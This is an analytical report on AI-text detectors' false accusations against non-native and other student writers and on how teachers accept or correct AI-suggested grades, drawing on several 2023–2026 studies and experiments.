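N is the number of words, or more precisely tokens. The perplexity is 10 if the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, and 50 if it gives every word 1 in 50. LLMs tend to choose probable words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing.

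People also write predictable prose. After "on the other", nearly any model will predict "hand". A student who knows few English words, or who has learned to build every essay from stock phrases, will use many such sequences, so their writing can have low perplexity without any help from AI. Mistakes such as misspellings raise perplexity because they are improbable.

Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from thousands of examples of human and machine writing and may not use perplexity. Usually, no one can tell which features of an essay led a classifier to flag it.

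### Non-native writers

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) revisits the study that made this problem widely known. In 2023, Liang and others ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by US eighth-graders, all written by people. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays.

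Liang and others then had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors flagged far fewer of the edited essays, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). This is good evidence that vocabulary mattered, because an accurate detector should have flagged more of the essays after ChatGPT edited them. But the original comparison was small, and its two groups differed in age and task as well as first language.

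Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays and on essays in Czech. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used the commercial detector GPTZero on applications to a US master's programme, including three years of applications submitted before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022.

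| Test | Writers | Detector | Human writing wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and others | Chinese students / US eighth-graders, in English | Seven, averaged | 61% / 5% |
| Al Ali and colleagues | The same essays | Plagramme | 23% / 0% |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Non-native / native writers, in Czech | Plagramme | 2% / 1% |
| Isley and colleagues | International / US applicants | GPTZero | Almost none, with no sign of a difference |
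| Park and colleagues | Non-native academics only | Thirteen | 0% to 100%, depending on the detector |

The bias depends on the tool, the language and the writers. In Czech, non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native writers' essays, probably because learners make many mistakes with the language's complicated word endings. Plagramme's errors on the English essays were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so something other than high predictability must explain that gap.

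Isley and colleagues provide the best evidence that a current detector can be fair to non-native writers, but their result may not apply to schools. They studied applicants to a competitive master's programme, who write much better English than most 13-year-old language learners. They also counted only GPTZero's high-confidence flags, whereas a teacher may act on weaker ones. GPTZero's maker gave the researchers free access to the tool.

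Park and colleagues had no native English writers for comparison, so they measured error rates but not bias. They also compared each manuscript with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Editing cut one detector's false positives from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so polishing the English does not reliably protect writers from false flags. Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

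Students who use AI only to correct or translate their own sentences also risk being flagged. Language learners have more reason than most to want such help. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 64–80% of published abstracts with light AI edits, while GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Whether such a flag on student work is a mistake depends on the rules for the assignment. By contrast, more than 96% of AI rewrites got past both detectors after a further step to make them seem human.

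### Why better detectors may still accuse honest students

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that no detector can avoid false accusations if it sees only one piece of text and has no record of how the student normally writes. The argument uses a standard result about telling two sources of text apart:

false-accusation rate ≥ detection rate − distance

The distance is 0 if a student's writing is indistinguishable from AI output and 1 if the two never overlap. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays. A student whose distance from AI is 0.85 will then have at least 5% of their honest essays flagged, however well the detector is built. For a student at 0.95, the formula gives no minimum above zero. Garland's argument shows that students who write like an LLM are at risk of being falsely flagged, but not how many such students there are. It is compatible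 with the very low error rates in Isley and colleagues' study if few of those applicants wrote that way.

### How many innocent students get flagged

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when a school checks a lot of honest work. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 essays from each of two groups. It wrongly flags 1% of honest essays in group A and 5% in group B, and catches 80% of AI-written essays in both. If AI wrote a tenth of the essays, each group has 900 honest essays and 100 AI-written ones:

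- In group A, the detector flags 9 honest essays and 80 AI-written ones, so 10% of the flagged students are innocent.
- In group B, it flags 45 honest essays and 80 AI-written ones, so 36% of the flagged students are innocent.

The same flag is much weaker evidence against a student in group B. How weak also depends on how common AI use is:

| Share of essays written by AI | Innocent students flagged, A / B | Innocent share of those flagged, A / B |
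|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 / 49 | 38% / 75% |
| 10% | 9 / 45 | 10% / 36% |
| 50% | 5 / 25 | 1% / 6% |

A teacher rarely knows which row applies. In Isley and colleagues' study, 56% of applicants in the latest year submitted at least one essay that AI had probably written, but the share may be close to zero in a class that writes by hand under supervision.

A second flag on the same student also adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two flags are not independent. If the student's natural style triggered the detector once, it will probably do so again.

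Vanderbilt University made a simpler version of this calculation when it switched off the AI detector from Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so an error rate of 1% could have meant about 750 false flags in a year.

### Other groups that may face false accusations

In British surveys, women worry more than men about false accusations, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026). This doesn't show that women are accused more often, but the worry could discourage some of them from using AI in ways their university allows.

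The evidence on autistic students is only anecdotal so far. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions reports that both people and detectors may mistake autistic writing styles for AI.

### What a label does to a teacher's judgement

A label could affect how a teacher interprets what the student does next. A teacher who has seen "high risk" may read a late assignment as the start of a decline, and one who has seen "AI-generated" may distrust the student's next good essay. None of the DEWS or detector studies described above measured whether teachers' marks changed after a student was flagged.

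The closest evidence comes from Isley and colleagues, who asked five admissions officers to rate essays and say how likely it was that AI had written each one. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured quality and for whether GPTZero had classified them as AI-written. Suspicion itself may have lowered the ratings, but officers could also have become suspicious because an essay was dull in a way the quality measure missed. The suspicions were also often doubtful, since GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that officers thought were more likely AI than human. Researchers would need to attach labels at random to identical essays to find out what effect a label has.

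### Who has to prove what

A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the source that a student copied, and the student can dispute the match. An AI detector gives only a probability, so there is no source to examine. If a school treats that number as proof, the student has to prove that they didn't use AI. Students who don't know they have a risk score can't correct errors in the attendance record used to calculate it.

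Evidence of how a student wrote an essay is more useful than a second opinion on the finished text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends records such as keystroke logs, and points out that detectors may disagree about the same essay. It also calls for rules agreed across an institution, so that the standard of proof doesn't depend on which teacher a student has. Garland argues that a detector score should never be the only evidence in a misconduct case.

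In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts declined to order a high school to raise the grade of a student it had punished for using AI on a history project. The school had much more evidence than a detector's flag. The document's revision history showed large pasted passages and far less time spent on the work than classmates had needed. The project also cited books that didn't exist.

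Revision histories could also create inequality, although this is an inference that the studies above did not test. A student who types every draft into a school account has a complete record, but one who drafts on paper because the family shares a computer, then types up the finished essay in one sitting, has a history that looks much like a cheat's.

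## Do teachers correct the machine's mistakes?

Schools that let AI suggest grades usually rely on teachers to catch its mistakes. Teachers are better placed to catch a wrong grade than a wrong risk score because they can reread the student's work. They may override the AI by replacing its grade with their own, or defer to it by keeping all or part of its grade when their own reading would lead to a different one.

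In the most direct test, a Greek study titled *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 working teachers a deliberately wrong mark and asked what mark the work deserved.

### One exercise and one wrong mark

Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a student's answers to its five parts. A list showed which parts were right and which were wrong. The screen also showed an earlier mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague, and others were told that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

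The 5 was always three points out. In the harsh version, four of the five parts were right, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one part was right, so it deserved a 2. A computer assigned each teacher at random to one of the four combinations of source and error. The main outcome was how far the teacher's own grade ended up from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

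A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The news site Silicon Canals noticed that the paper's text and its results table give slightly different averages. The figures here come from the table, and the differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

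### The pull of any suggested mark

Teachers left much of the error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had given the 5. On average, 46% of the three-point error remained in the harsh version and 64% in the lenient one. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a number they have already seen. Jason Gulya described the same effect when he said that a marker can't unsee an 89.

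The larger gap in the lenient version probably has a second cause. Silicon Canals suggests that teachers also tend to nudge marks upwards, which brings them closer to a fair 8 but further from a fair 2. A simple model separates the two effects. Let w be the share of the distance from the fair mark to the suggested 5 that teachers give way on, and u the number of points they add out of generosity:

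harsh gap = 3w − u

lenient gap = 3w + u

For a colleague's mark, the two averages give a w of about 0.55 and a u of about 0.27, meaning that teachers moved slightly more than half the distance from the fair mark to the colleague's mark and then added about a quarter of a point. These figures are rough because the model assumes that nearly all grades fell between 5 and the fair mark.

Anchoring probably explains much of the gap, but the experiment can't measure its effect because no teacher marked the exercise without a suggestion. The suggested 5 was also the middle of the scale, so a teacher with central tendency bias would have marked closer to 5 even without an earlier grader. Other teachers may have given partial credit for answers listed as wrong.

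### What the AI label added

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an algorithm had set it. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% in the paper's summary comes from a difference of 0.30 points, adjusted for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Random assignment should have made the groups similar to begin with, so a reasonable estimate of the effect is 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

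When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is so imprecise that its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues also tested directly whether the label's effect differed between the two versions, and report that it did.

The paper describes the result as deference to harsh AI marks. But if the label simply made teachers give more weight to the suggestion, the gap should have grown in both versions, and it shrank slightly in the lenient one. Applying the same simple model to the AI averages gives a w of about 0.57, almost the same as for a colleague's mark, and a u of only 0.11. The averages fit at least as well with the explanation that teachers were a little stricter whenever they thought a machine had marked first. That would also produce a difference between the two versions, because greater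 strictness moves a grade away from a fair 8 and towards a fair 2. The lenient result is too uncertain to decide between the explanations, but the outcome for a student with a harsh AI mark is the same under both.

The contrast also calls for caution because the public part of the study's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks. It describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. The researchers may have planned to compare harsh and lenient marks in the part that isn't public, but the contrast would be much more convincing if a repeat of the experiment found it again.

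### Which teachers deferred most

In the harsh version, the AI label had a significant effect in four groups of teachers:

- 0.53 points among humanities teachers
- 0.49 points among those who rated their own technological literacy highly
- 0.46 points among those under 51
- 0.44 points among those with a master's degree or doctorate

The effect was small and not significant among science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, teachers less confident with technology, and teachers with only a first degree. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* therefore describes younger, more qualified and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

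Goulas and colleagues themselves advise more caution, noting that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't establish that the groups differ. If the estimates were 0.46 for younger teachers and 0.15 for older ones, each uncertain by 0.25 either way, the true effect could be 0.3 in both. The four groups presumably also share many members, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence.

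The suggested explanation for the humanities result is also doubtful. Goulas and colleagues think that teachers may rely more on an algorithm when the criteria are open to interpretation, but every teacher in this experiment had a list of right and wrong answers. The safest reading is that confidence with technology did not visibly protect teachers from the machine's mistakes. The study therefore doesn't support leaving the checking to a school's keenest AI users.

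### Whether teachers thought the machine was competent

After entering a grade, each teacher rated the earlier grader's ability, fairness, intent and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for its mark, on a scale from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to look for the reason behind the label's effect. The method, mediation analysis, multiplies two estimates:

indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on perceived ability) × (effect of perceived ability on the gap)

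In the harsh version, this came to 0.22 of the 0.30 points (73%) for ability and 0.14 points (47%) for responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed them one at a time. The researchers concluded that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they thought the algorithm was competent and accountable.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions, so the first term in the product should be negative unless the statistical controls reverse it. If it is negative, the product can be positive only if the second term is negative too. That would mean teachers who thought more highly of the grader corrected its harsh mark more, whereas deferring to competence would lead them to correct it less.

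The order of the questions is another weakness. Asking for the grade first kept the ratings from influencing it, but the grade could still affect the ratings. Silicon Canals points out that a teacher who has just left a mark unchanged has a reason to think well of whoever set it. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive rather than proof of a cause.

They also suggest that people see harshness itself as a sign of competence, and cite *Brilliant but cruel*, a 1983 paper by Amabile on perceptions of negative evaluators. In support, teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, but the gap was smaller in the harsh version. However, their opinion of the algorithm hardly changed between the two versions, so the gap seems to have shrunk because they thought less of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one. Perhaps teachers saw a colleague's harsh mark as a mistake to correct,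 but thought the algorithm was just applying the rules. This explanation fits the ratings better than the idea that harshness made the algorithm seem more competent, though the experiment didn't test it.

Teachers showed the effect even though they disliked AI grading in general. On the same scale, their average belief that AI can grade fairly was almost zero, and their willingness to let it grade was −1.0. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

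### How far a seven-minute survey reaches

The median teacher finished the survey in 7.2 minutes, and the teachers' answers had no effect on any student. All the teachers worked in ordinary day schools in Greece. They were older than Greek teachers in general (49 on average versus 40) and more likely to hold a doctorate (8% versus about 2%).

The list of right and wrong answers helped the researchers isolate the label's effect, because a teacher needed only simple arithmetic to find the fair mark. It also made the task unlike most marking, such as grading an ordinary essay, where a teacher has to judge the work before she can see that a mark is wrong. Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity, tiredness and time pressure could make teachers either rely more on the algorithm or judge more independently.

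In real grading, errors are also scattered among correct marks. A teacher with 150 draft marks doesn't know which ones need attention, and after 20 sensible ones she may well read the next less closely. The survey can't measure that kind of lapse, because each teacher checked just one mark and every mark in the survey was wrong.

### How much of an error survives review

Suppose that Eleni and Nikos both hand in work that deserves an 8. An AI tool gives Eleni an 8 and Nikos a 5, and their teacher reviews both marks. If she leaves Eleni's correct mark alone and corrects Nikos's by the average amount in the Greek study, about 1.6 of the three missing points stay missing:

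| | Eleni | Nikos |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the work deserves | 8 | 8 |
| Tool's mark | 8 | 5 |
| Mark after review | 8 | about 6.4 |

If the 5 had come from a colleague, Nikos would have ended up with about 6.6. The AI label therefore lowers his mark by 0.2 points, or 0.3 on the adjusted estimate, and he would lose the other 1.3 or 1.4 points whoever had set the mark. If an advanced class requires a 7, he misses it either way. These figures slightly overstate the average loss if some teachers in the study gave the work more than an 8, because the gap counts errors in both directions.

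An average remaining error of about 1.6 points could mean that every teacher moves the grade roughly halfway to the correct one, or that about half of them leave the 5 unchanged and the rest correct it fully. In the second case, Nikos's grade depends mostly on which teacher he has.

Error that remains after a teacher's review biases grades when the tool marks one group too harshly more often than another. Suppose the tool wrongly takes three points off 20% of the work in group A and 5% of the work in group B, and makes no other mistakes.

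The subgroup difference is then the points lost per error times the gap between those two shares:

- Before review, the difference is −3 × 0.15, or −0.45 points.
- After review, it is about −1.58 × 0.15, or −0.24 points.

Teacher review halves the bias in this example but doesn't remove it, even though the teacher treats both groups the same. The AI label accounts for only 0.03 to 0.05 of the remaining 0.24 points, so a school that told teachers the marks came from a colleague would remove little of that bias. Removing most of it would require teachers to correct wrong marks fully, whatever their source.

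The example assumes that teachers correct errors equally well for every student. The Greek study gave no information about who the student was, so it couldn't test this. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, have registered a trial that combines student names with AI help.

Teachers also only partly correct lenient errors. Based on the study's averages, a student who deserves a 2 but gets a 5 from the tool would end up with about 3.8. Many LLM graders bunch marks towards the middle, and on these figures a teacher's review would leave more than half of that bunching at both ends of the scale.

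### Trained markers checking real essays

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from actual marking. It followed 11 teaching assistants on a large economics course at a US university. The study's tool, FeedbackWriter, assessed whether an essay met each item in a detailed rubric, highlighted the sentences it had used and drafted a comment. The assistants could reverse any assessment and had to enter the scores themselves.

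The teachers reversed 11.3% of the tool's judgements, or nearly three per essay. In interviews, they said they expected the AI to make mistakes and formed their own view before checking its judgement. Their scores were also more consistent with one another when they used the tool, but relying on the same suggestions would produce consistency whether or not the suggestions were right.

Some errors probably got through. Lu and colleagues checked a GPT-4o scorer built the same way as the tool by having an independent expert judge 60 of the essays, item by item. The expert disagreed with the scorer on 15.4% of 2,100 judgements. If the tool was wrong equally often, the assistants would have left at least a quarter of its errors in place, even if every reversal was correct. This comparison is rough because it treats one expert's opinion as the truth and applies an error rate from a sample of essays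 to the whole course.

The number of reversals also fell, from more than four per essay on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues credit the second assignment's clearer rubric, which made the AI more accurate. The assistants may also have checked less closely as they got used to the tool. A separate error rate for each assignment would help distinguish between these explanations.

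The assistants found the tool stricter than they were, and several preferred it that way. If it wrongly marked an item as missing, they looked again, whereas a wrong "satisfied" might have led them to miss a real mistake. This is compatible with the Greek result. There, too, more of the error survived when the mark was lenient than when it was harsh, under both labels, though the difference was smaller under the AI label.

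Several things could explain why the assistants seem to have done better than the Greek teachers. The university had chosen them competitively and trained them to mark to a common standard. Each decision concerned one specific point, with the evidence highlighted, and they were marking for real students. They also spent about as long marking with the tool as without it, so a teacher who uses AI to finish sooner may not be able to check as carefully.

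### Rejecting suggestions that are right

A teacher can also make grades worse by overriding a correct suggestion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared decisions about tutoring made by tutors and by members of the public recruited online. When the AI gave a correct suggestion with no explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 21% of the time, compared with 13% for the public. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI help, so the tutors' extra errors seem to come more from distrust of the AI than from lack of skill.

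*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar attitudes among 19 teachers in a small school pilot. They valued quick AI comments on students' work but distrusted automated scores. The Greek results suggest that teachers with such attitudes may still not correct the scores.

Following a tool's suggestions is a good habit when they are usually right. In an early experiment for *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave human graders an LLM's scores and explanations for English essays by Chinese high-school students. Both novices and experts graded more accurately with this help, and the novices reached roughly the level of experts. The tendency to follow the tool, which hurts Nikos, would help a student whose tired teacher was about to give a wrong mark when the tool had the right one.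 The effect on grades depends on whether teachers can tell when the tool is right and when it is wrong.

One obvious way to reduce the AI's influence is to have teachers make their own judgement before they see its answer, but the evidence from education is thin so far. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues asked 59 trainee teachers to predict students' final grades from information such as absences and earlier marks. About half saw the AI's prediction first, and the rest saw it after making their own. The order made no significant difference to their errors, although those who judged first were less confident in their final answers. The study was small, and predicting a grade from a student's record is a different task from grading an essay.

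### Whether explanations help

Many AI graders give reasons along with a mark. Those reasons could help a teacher to spot a mistake, or could simply make a wrong mark more persuasive. The Greek team designed a second trial to find out. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and divide them between three conditions:

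- no suggested grade
- an AI grade
- the same AI grade with a little context about the task and rubric and a one-sentence reason

Some of the AI grades would be right and others wrong, so the trial could measure whether teachers accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. It would also measure how teachers mark the same work without an AI suggestion, which the first experiment did not. The survey was due to end in November 2025, but the trial's registry entry lists no results.

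An experiment with people who weren't teachers suggests that explanations may not be enough to get people to correct an AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that chance could easily produce. If teachers respond the same way, explanations will improve grades overall when the tool is usually right, but they won't help the students it marks wrongly.

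## Would teachers marking alone be fairer?

A teacher who leaves some of an AI tool's mistakes uncorrected may still mark more fairly than she would have without it. The argument for AI as the fairer marker is that a program needn't know who wrote the work, doesn't get tired, and can apply the same rubric to every student in every school.

Each advantage is real but limited. Some programs mark certain groups' writing differently even without seeing students' names, and the LLMs in Jadhav and colleagues' test penalised informal essays even after being told not to.

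Tiredness seems to affect human graders. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed grading records from a large US university. Graders scored the 51st to 60th assignments in a batch 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, and their comments became more negative and less polite. Students also asked for more re-marks of work graded late in a batch, which suggests that the graders were getting worse at the job and not just better at spotting mistakes.

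An LLM doesn't tire, but *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate software engineering courses, found that the history of a session, including work already marked, can bias later grades. It recommends marking each submission in a separate session. This is easy to do with a program, but a teacher can't forget earlier essays.

### The same work under different names

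In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, David Quinn of the University of Southern California describes his experiment in which 1,549 US teachers marked a second-grader's handwritten story about his weekend. Quinn randomly varied only the name of the boy's brother, using Dashawn to suggest a Black author and Connor to suggest a white one. Teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, without any criteria to follow. They then scored it on a four-point rubric that asked only how well it recounted an event.

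On the vague scale, about 30% of teachers rated the Dashawn version at grade level or above, compared with 35% for the Connor version, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. With the rubric, about 37% rated each version as recounting the event with at least some detail.

The first gap is good evidence that the name changed teachers' judgements, though its size is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the percentages, runs from almost zero to about 9 points. The evidence about the rubric is weaker because every teacher used it second and the two scales differed in length and in the question teachers answered. The rubric result also has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so a modest gap could have remained.

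Two European experiments found no gap in marks. *Can Racial Bias in Teachers’ Decisions Be Reduced?* gives preliminary results from a 2025 experiment in which 631 French teachers each graded an essay and recommended an academic track for the student. The researchers varied whether the student's name suggested French or North African origin, how the student's behaviour was described, and whether teachers had a rubric. The teachers graded both groups alike, but judged the North African students to have less potential and discriminated against them in track recommendations. The summary gives no effect sizes.

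Kisfalusi, Hermann and Keller (2024), in *Discrimination in track recommendation but not in grading*, found the same pattern in Hungary. In their experiment, 413 teachers each marked six tests under randomly assigned names, some typical of the Roma minority. Roma names lowered the average score by 0.01 points out of 30, and the confidence interval rules out a penalty of more than about a quarter of a point. But teachers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to recommend a Roma student for a track leading to the final school exam. That effect is small and is no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for testing several outcomes.

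The most likely explanation is that a test gives a teacher something definite to mark, while a recommendation requires the teacher to guess about the student's future. When teachers have less information about the individual, they may fall back on beliefs about the group. Quinn's vague scale also left a lot to the teacher's discretion. If this is right, hiding names from an AI marker would have changed little in the French and Hungarian grades, and the teacher's recommendation would still have been biased.

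These experiments isolate the effect of a name on the mark given to a stranger's work, so they can't show how teachers mark students they have known for a year.

### Test scores against teachers' grades

To study real students, researchers compare teachers' grades with tests that outsiders mark without names. Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026), in *Discrimination in Grading?*, did this for about 93,000 German students in German and 81,000 in mathematics, all in grades 4 or 9. They counted students as ethnic minority if they or a parent had been born abroad. The calculation compares two gaps, each in standard deviations:

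grading difference = (minority gap in test scores) − (minority gap in teachers' grades)

Teachers graded minority students more generously, relative to their test scores, than other students. In German, minority students were 0.62 behind on the test but only 0.36 behind in their teachers' grades. In mathematics, they were 0.46 behind on the test and 0.26 behind in grades.

About half of this grading advantage came from minority students being in classes or schools with more lenient grading. The other half remained when the researchers compared students with the same teacher. Weak German on the test doesn't seem to explain all of it, because minority students also had a grading advantage in English as a foreign language.

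The comparison works only if tests and grades measure the same skills. It also assumes that a student who is one standard deviation lower on the test should be one standard deviation lower in the grades. Bredtmann and colleagues' other analyses show how much depends on that second assumption:

| Method, for grades in German | Fall in grade that goes with a one-SD lower test score | Estimated advantage for minority students |
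|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.65 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Regression that corrects for noise in the test | 0.93 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Difference between the two gaps | 1 SD, by assumption | 0.26 SD, about half of it within classes |

The two regressions compare classmates with similar family backgrounds. Noise in the test makes the first estimate too low. The last estimate may be too high, because German grades also depend on speaking in class. If minority students did as well as their classmates on that part of the grade, the gap would be smaller in grades than on the test even if the teacher were unbiased. So the size of the advantage is uncertain, but none of the three methods suggests that German teachers under-mark minority students.

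If schools replaced these teachers with an AI program that exactly reproduced the test scores, the minority gap in German grades would grow from 0.36 to 0.62 standard deviations. People would disagree about whether to call that more accurate or less fair.

Elsewhere, teachers' biases favour different groups. Zhu (2024), in *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers’ Evaluations of Student Achievement*, corrected US data for noise in the tests and found that teachers rated Black students higher than White students with the same test performance. But Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, found bias in favour of White and female students in England.

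The English researchers studied teachers who had to give each student a grade and rank the students within each grade. The lowest-ranked student with an A and the highest-ranked student with a B should be nearly equal. If the students just above these boundaries are more often white or female than those just below, teachers probably favoured white or female students when deciding who got the higher grade. This method needs no test score, but it could miss a prejudice that pushed a student far down the ranking. These decisions mattered because students just above a boundary were significantly more likely to go to university.

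### Bias that varies and bias that repeats

Teachers in the same country also differ. *First Impressions Matter*, a study of fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in North Carolina, found that new teachers whose Black students had relatively low scores went on to judge later Black students more negatively than their White classmates. In Quinn's exploratory results, White teachers were about 8 points less likely to put the Dashawn version at grade level, while teachers of colour showed no gap. A test of the teachers' unconscious associations didn't predict who would mark unfairly.

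A student who has a harsh teacher this year may have a fair one next year. But if every teacher uses the same model, the student faces its bias in every class.

Suppose a student gets ten marks in a year, all for work that deserves a 6 out of 10, and needs a certain average to enter an advanced class. One marker in five takes a point off all work by students from her group, and the rest are fair. The table shows how many of 1,000 such students would miss out if ten teachers did the marking, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being biased, and how many would miss out if a single tool with the same chance of bias did it all.

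| Average needed | Ten teachers | One tool, if biased (1 chance in 5) | One tool, if fair (4 chances in 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | about 6 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5.9 | about 620 | 1,000 | 0 |

The expected loss is 0.2 points per mark whether teachers mark alone or use the tool. With a cut-off of 5.5, a student marked by teachers alone misses out only if at least six of her ten teachers are biased, which is very unlikely. With the tool, there is a one-in-five chance that the whole group misses out. But independent errors aren't always safer. With a cut-off of 5.9, two biased teachers are enough to keep her out, so most of the group miss out every time if teachers mark alone, while with the tool the group still has a four-in-five chance of being treated fairly.

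Real teachers are not fully independent, because they can share a stereotype. Quinn's 4.7-point gap is an average over more than 1,500 teachers, so it is the part of their bias that did not cancel out. Different AI models can also err in the same direction, as they did in OpRaise's test, so using several may not give the protection that ten independent teachers would.

Even when software doesn't score work, it can also turn chance bad luck into a disadvantage for a whole group of students. Canvas, the course software in Pei and colleagues' study, lists students' work by surname unless the grader changes the order. Grader fatigue once hurt whoever happened to be at the bottom of the pile, but this default puts the same students there repeatedly. According to The Hechinger Report, students with surnames from U to Z lose about 0.6 points out of 100. When graders worked backwards from Z, the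 disadvantage moved to students at the start of the alphabet, which is strong evidence that the order caused it.

The same example shows that one correction can fix a shared error for everybody, since Canvas could shuffle the work for every course at once. A shared bias, such as GPT-4o's tendency to give few top scores, is also easy to see across thousands of essays, while a single teacher's bias may never show up in a class of 30. A repeated bias therefore does more harm if nobody looks for it, but it is easier to find and remove.

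### When knowing the student helps

Knowing a student can bias a teacher's marking, but it can also make it fairer. Suppose a girl hands in half an essay because she spent the week at the hospital with her brother. A program has only the half-essay to go on, but a teacher who knows what happened can give her another week. That is fairer than marking what she has, and she still has to meet the same standard as everyone else.

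The teacher could instead give the half-essay a full mark. Bredtmann and colleagues give arguments for and against this kind of generosity. Grades affect track recommendations and university entry, so higher marks can offset some of a disadvantaged student's difficulties. But an inflated grade may lead the student and her parents to think she needs less help than she does. It may also reflect a belief that students like her can't do better, and low expectations can hold them back.

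The German data contain signs of both motives. Teachers who said they demanded less from weaker students gave minority students an advantage of 0.32 standard deviations in German, compared with 0.18 from other teachers. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant in mathematics. The survey question did not mention minority students, and the researchers can't tell whether teachers were deliberately compensating or simply expected less.

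The advantage also appeared only in classes with an above-median share of minority students and in classes with below-median test scores. That looks more like an easier standard for certain classes than attention to each student's circumstances, though part of the advantage remained among students with the same teacher. Teachers can most easily defend using what they know about a student when it concerns something that happened to that student, such as an illness, and when they can openly give it as the reason for a decision.

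### A trial that varies names and AI help together

None of these studies compares teachers marking alone with the same kind of teachers marking with AI. Goulas and colleagues designed their *Teacher Biases and AI* trial to do this with 3,000 teachers, each of whom would mark one real student's handwritten answers under a randomly assigned name. The teachers would work under one of four conditions:

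- 1,000 without AI
- 1,000 with an untrained chatbot
- 500 with an assistant trained to give fair guidance
- 500 with an assistant trained to give harsh guidance

The group without AI would show how far a name alone changes teachers' marks. The effect of AI on bias is then:

change in bias = name gap with AI − name gap without AI

If the gap in grades between names shrank when teachers used the fair assistant, that would be direct evidence that AI can make a teacher's marking less biased. The harsh assistant is there to test whether teachers correct bad suggestions equally for all students. If they corrected harsh advice more for one name than for another, the students would still get different grades even though the tool treated them the same.

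The survey was due to run from 23 January to 10 July 2026. Its registry entry, last updated in January, gives no results.

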